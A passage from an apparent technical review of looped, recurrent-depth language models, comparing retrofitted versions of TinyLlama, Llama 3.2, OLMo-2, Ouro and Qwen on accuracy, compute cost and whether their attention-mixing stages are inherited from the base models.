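| OLMo-2, MATH | 3.4 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.2, GSM8K | 4.9 | 37.1 | 40.0 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.2, MATH | 4.3 | 27.4 | 28.9 | 31.5 |

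The looped models score higher throughout, but they also used more training compute on the same tokens. By the formula above, training with a mean of 32 recurrences takes about four times as much compute as training the unlooped model, even with the curriculum. A mean of 4 takes about 1.2 times as much for TinyLlama and 1.4 times for the other two. At this smaller mean, where compute is close to equal, looping adds 11 points on GSM8K for TinyLlama but only 3 for Llama.

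McLeish and colleagues also plotted accuracy against training compute. At small budgets the looped models were about as accurate as the unlooped ones, and they kept improving after the unlooped models had levelled off. Extra compute at test time accounts for some of the gain in the table, but a little is enough for an advantage. With two loops, the TinyLlama conversion trained with a mean of 4 loops uses about 9% more computation per token than the original and scores 32.4% on GSM8K, compared with 26.6% for the original.

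After the mathematical training, accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 59.1% to about 45% in both the looped and the unlooped TinyLlama, so the choice of text probably caused the drop rather than the conversion.

### Which stages end up inside the loop?

Retrofitted Llama's mixing profile has an average correlation of 0.89 with that of Llama 3.2 1B, the highest of the four main models. Its residual entropy also rises and falls much as Llama's does. Blayney and colleagues found the same resemblance in the retrofitted versions of OLMo-2 and TinyLlama, but published only curves for these, not correlations.

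The role of each part follows from where McLeish and colleagues divided the original model. Llama's prelude comes from the first 25% of the original depth, its recurrent block from between 37.5% and 75%, and its coda from the last 25%. If the original model's middle stage ran from about 20% to 85% of the depth, all six layers of the recurrent block came from that stage. So did TinyLlama's block, which comes from between 45% and 82%.

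A loop of Retrofitted Llama repeats less than a loop of Ouro does, because the layers that take in the input and prepare the prediction run only once. The six looped layers repeat only the kind of work they already did in the base model.

The prelude probably helps keep that work the same. It contains the layer that creates the massive activations, which this model needs to keep its stages. The adapter shrinks the old state and adds the prelude's output again, so each loop can receive a fresh copy of the signal that the block's attention heads relied on before the conversion.

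The correlation of 0.89 measures only indirectly how well each layer kept its role, partly because the comparison matches layers by relative depth rather than by origin. The block's first layer came from layer 7 of Llama, but its relative depth corresponds to layers 5 and 6 of the 16-layer original, the two that McLeish and colleagues removed. Comparing each surviving layer with the layer it came from would test inheritance more directly.

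Blayney and colleagues also note that models retrofitted with fewer loops show similar mixing patterns. Yet the number of loops used in training strongly affects what a single loop can achieve. The Llama conversion trained with a mean of 4 loops scores 26.4% on GSM8K with one loop. The version trained with a mean of 32 scores only 6.4% with one loop, 25.5% with two and 44.6% with four. If the two versions spread attention in much the same way, training with more loops has changed how much each loop contributes without changing the broad pattern of attention. It would also mean that a first loop with an ordinary mixing profile doesn't show that the model could stop there.

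### Inheritance or emergence?

The layers of a retrofitted model already had their roles before looped training, so the stages did not emerge during that training. The conversion also used only 50 billion tokens, which is less than 2% of the 3 trillion used to train TinyLlama originally and about 0.6% of the 9 trillion used for Llama 3.2 1B.

The curriculum may have made it easier for the layers to keep their old roles. It starts with a mean of one loop, so at first the model works almost like an ordinary one with some layers missing. If the models Blayney and colleagues examined followed this curriculum, both the starting weights and the early training favoured the ordinary pattern. A conversion that used a mean of 32 loops from the start would show whether the starting weights alone are enough to preserve that pattern.

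We can only infer that the retrofitted models inherited their stages from the ordinary models they were converted from. Parcae develops ordinary stages when trained from random weights, so the retrofitted models might have developed similar stages whatever their starting weights. To rule this out, we need to compare models that share a design, data and training schedule and differ only in their starting weights.

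McLeish and colleagues trained such a pair for another purpose. Both models had two layers in the prelude, four in the block and two in the coda, and trained on about 120 billion tokens of educational web text with a mean of 32 loops. One started from Llama's layers and the other from random weights. With 32 loops, the model initialized from Llama scored 55.6% on HellaSwag and the randomly initialized model scored 48.3%. McLeish and colleagues extrapolated the two loss curves and estimated that the randomly initialized model would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up.

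The starting weights gave a lasting advantage in performance. Measuring mixing scores for the same two models would show whether those weights also affected the stages. Inheritance would explain Llama's profile if only the model that started from Llama had it. If both models had it, their shared design and training would be enough to produce it.

A test that needs less compute would use the three existing retrofitted models. Their base models have different training data and tokenizers, and OLMo-2 also differs from the other two in where it normalises. If the stages are inherited, each converted model should resemble its own base model more than the other two base models. A high correlation with all three base models would suggest a pattern that most language models share.

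### Two sets of stages in Ouro 2.6B

Ouro 2.6B provides a natural experiment on starting weights. Zhu and colleagues made its 48-layer block by copying the original 24 layers, then trained the larger model further. Each copy could change independently during this training, so the 48 layers could have become one long sequence with mixing near the beginning and refinement near the end.

Blayney and colleagues found that each half of the block follows the Llama pattern by itself, so one loop contains two rounds of the stages and four loops contain eight. Ouro 1.4B has the same kind of layer and general layout, but only one round per loop. The duplicated starting weights are the most likely reason for the difference, as Blayney and colleagues suggest.

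There is no control experiment with a 48-layer Ouro trained from random weights. A block of that depth might form two rounds of stages without any copying, although this seems unlikely because ordinary models of various depths form a single sequence. The evidence for the two halves also consists of overlaid curves without correlations, and Ouro 1.4B matches Llama only moderately.

Copying the layers also disrupted the model much less than retrofitting an ordinary model does. Running the 48 copied layers once is almost the same as running the original 24 twice, apart from the normalisation at the end of each loop. The original layers had already learned to work on their own output, so the copies received familiar states from the start. Training therefore had little damage to repair, and there was little pressure to rearrange the stages. The experiment shows that stages can persist through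 long training once they are in place, but not that they would survive a more disruptive change.

Each half may also have kept its attention pattern without still computing everything it did before the duplication. In Ouro 2.6B, Wang and Reid could usually read the actual next token from the state at the end of a loop, but rarely in the middle. The first copy ends at layer 24, where training rewarded a readable prediction before the duplication. Afterwards, training rewarded one only after layer 48. If the readings are also low at layer 24, the first half still has the attention pattern of a complete model but no longer ends with a prediction.

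### Other ways to convert a model

Most evidence from other conversions concerns performance, but their designs suggest what a conversion must preserve. McLeish and colleagues describe an earlier method by Bae and colleagues (2024) that keeps the overall shape of the base model and uses only two or three loops, so the same layers must replace layers at several depths. The method needed small trained corrections to the weights to recover the original performance, and more loops made the model worse. We would expect this if each layer had learned to perform one stage and could not easily perform another.

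*Encode, Think, Decode* (Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda, 2025) avoids this problem by looping a selected middle block and keeping every layer of the base model. According to McLeish and colleagues, the method converts OLMo models and trains them with a fixed number of loops, without injecting the input. They call the improvements modest and point out that the results don't take compute into account. Mixing scores for these models would show whether inherited stages need a fresh copy of the input.

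Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, converted Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct into a looped model, aiming to preserve its original function exactly. The model's 24 layers became a prelude of 6, a looped block of 12 and a coda of 6. With one loop, every layer runs once in its original order and the additions for looping are inactive, so before training the converted model computes the same function as the base model. After Shapiro trained the loop, the one-loop version was still no worse than the base model on a set of ARC questions, by a criterion fixed in advance.

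The difficulty starts with the second loop, when the block's first layer receives the output of its last layer. In the base model, that first layer only ever received the output of the prelude. Shapiro reports that looping without fresh access to the input drives the state away from anything the layers met in their original training within a few loops. A "bridge" between loops is meant to correct this. If $h$ is the block's output, $p$ the normalised output of the prelude and $g$ a learned gate, the next loop starts from

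$$u = h + g\,(W_p\,p + W_s\,h - h).$$

When $g$ is 0, the old state stays unchanged, and when $g$ is 1, a learned mixture of the input and the old state replaces it. The input and the state have separate matrices, $W_p$ and $W_s$, so the model can learn to treat them differently.

Shapiro tested this design on a task that follows a chain of names through a scrambled list of rules. At first, the loss rewarded the model for completing one step in each loop. Later it rewarded only the final answer, but the model continued to take one step per loop. It maintained 70% accuracy on chains of up to 18 steps, about 1.5 times as long as those in its step-by-step training. As in Ouro 2.6B, the organisation produced by earlier training persisted after training no longer required it.

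Very little of the model had to change. Training the whole block and the bridge, about 181 million parameters, gave 84.0% accuracy. Freezing all the original weights and training only 6 million new parameters, in the bridge and in small corrections to the block, gave 83.8%. Because so much of the base model was unchanged, its stages may well have survived, but Shapiro's readings of the state don't show whether they did. The readings identify which name the state encodes after each loop, and so how far the task has advanced, but not what successive layers do within a loop.

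Iyengar, Geiger and Kühne (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Vision—Language Models from Pretrained Backbones*, applied the layout of McLeish and colleagues to a model that answers questions about images. They removed the same six layers from its language component, TinyLlama, and looped the eight-layer block six times, for 56 virtual layers in all. They repaired the model in three steps: training the language component on text alone, realigning the part that feeds it images, and training everything together on visual instructions. In the first and last steps, an extra loss term also trained the looped model to match the original model's output probabilities.

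The comparison separates the effect of looping from that of the repair training. Averaged over nine visual benchmarks, the original model scored 52.9%, and the same repair training raised it to 55.8%. The version with six layers missing and no looping scored 52.4% after repair training. The looped version stores the same layers and scored 58.1%, so looping added 5.7 points. Iyengar and colleagues used a single random seed, so chance could partly explain the smaller differences between designs.

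They also tried Parcae's way of combining the input with the old state, which is designed to keep the loop stable. It did worse than using no adapter at all, and the plain linear adapter did best. Instability may not do much harm over only six loops, and it may matter more whether the adapter produces states the inherited layers can use.

These results measure accuracy, but one suggests a way to test what preserves the stages. The model that Iyengar and colleagues trained with a fixed number of loops worked only at that number. A version trained with a random number of loops also worked at other depths, although it did not improve beyond the depth used in training. Both versions start from the same weights and receive the input in every loop. If early loops resemble an ordinary model only when any loop might be the last, the random version should show the inherited pattern in every loop,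 and the fixed version should show it mainly in the last. If both versions show it in every loop, the starting weights are probably enough to preserve it.
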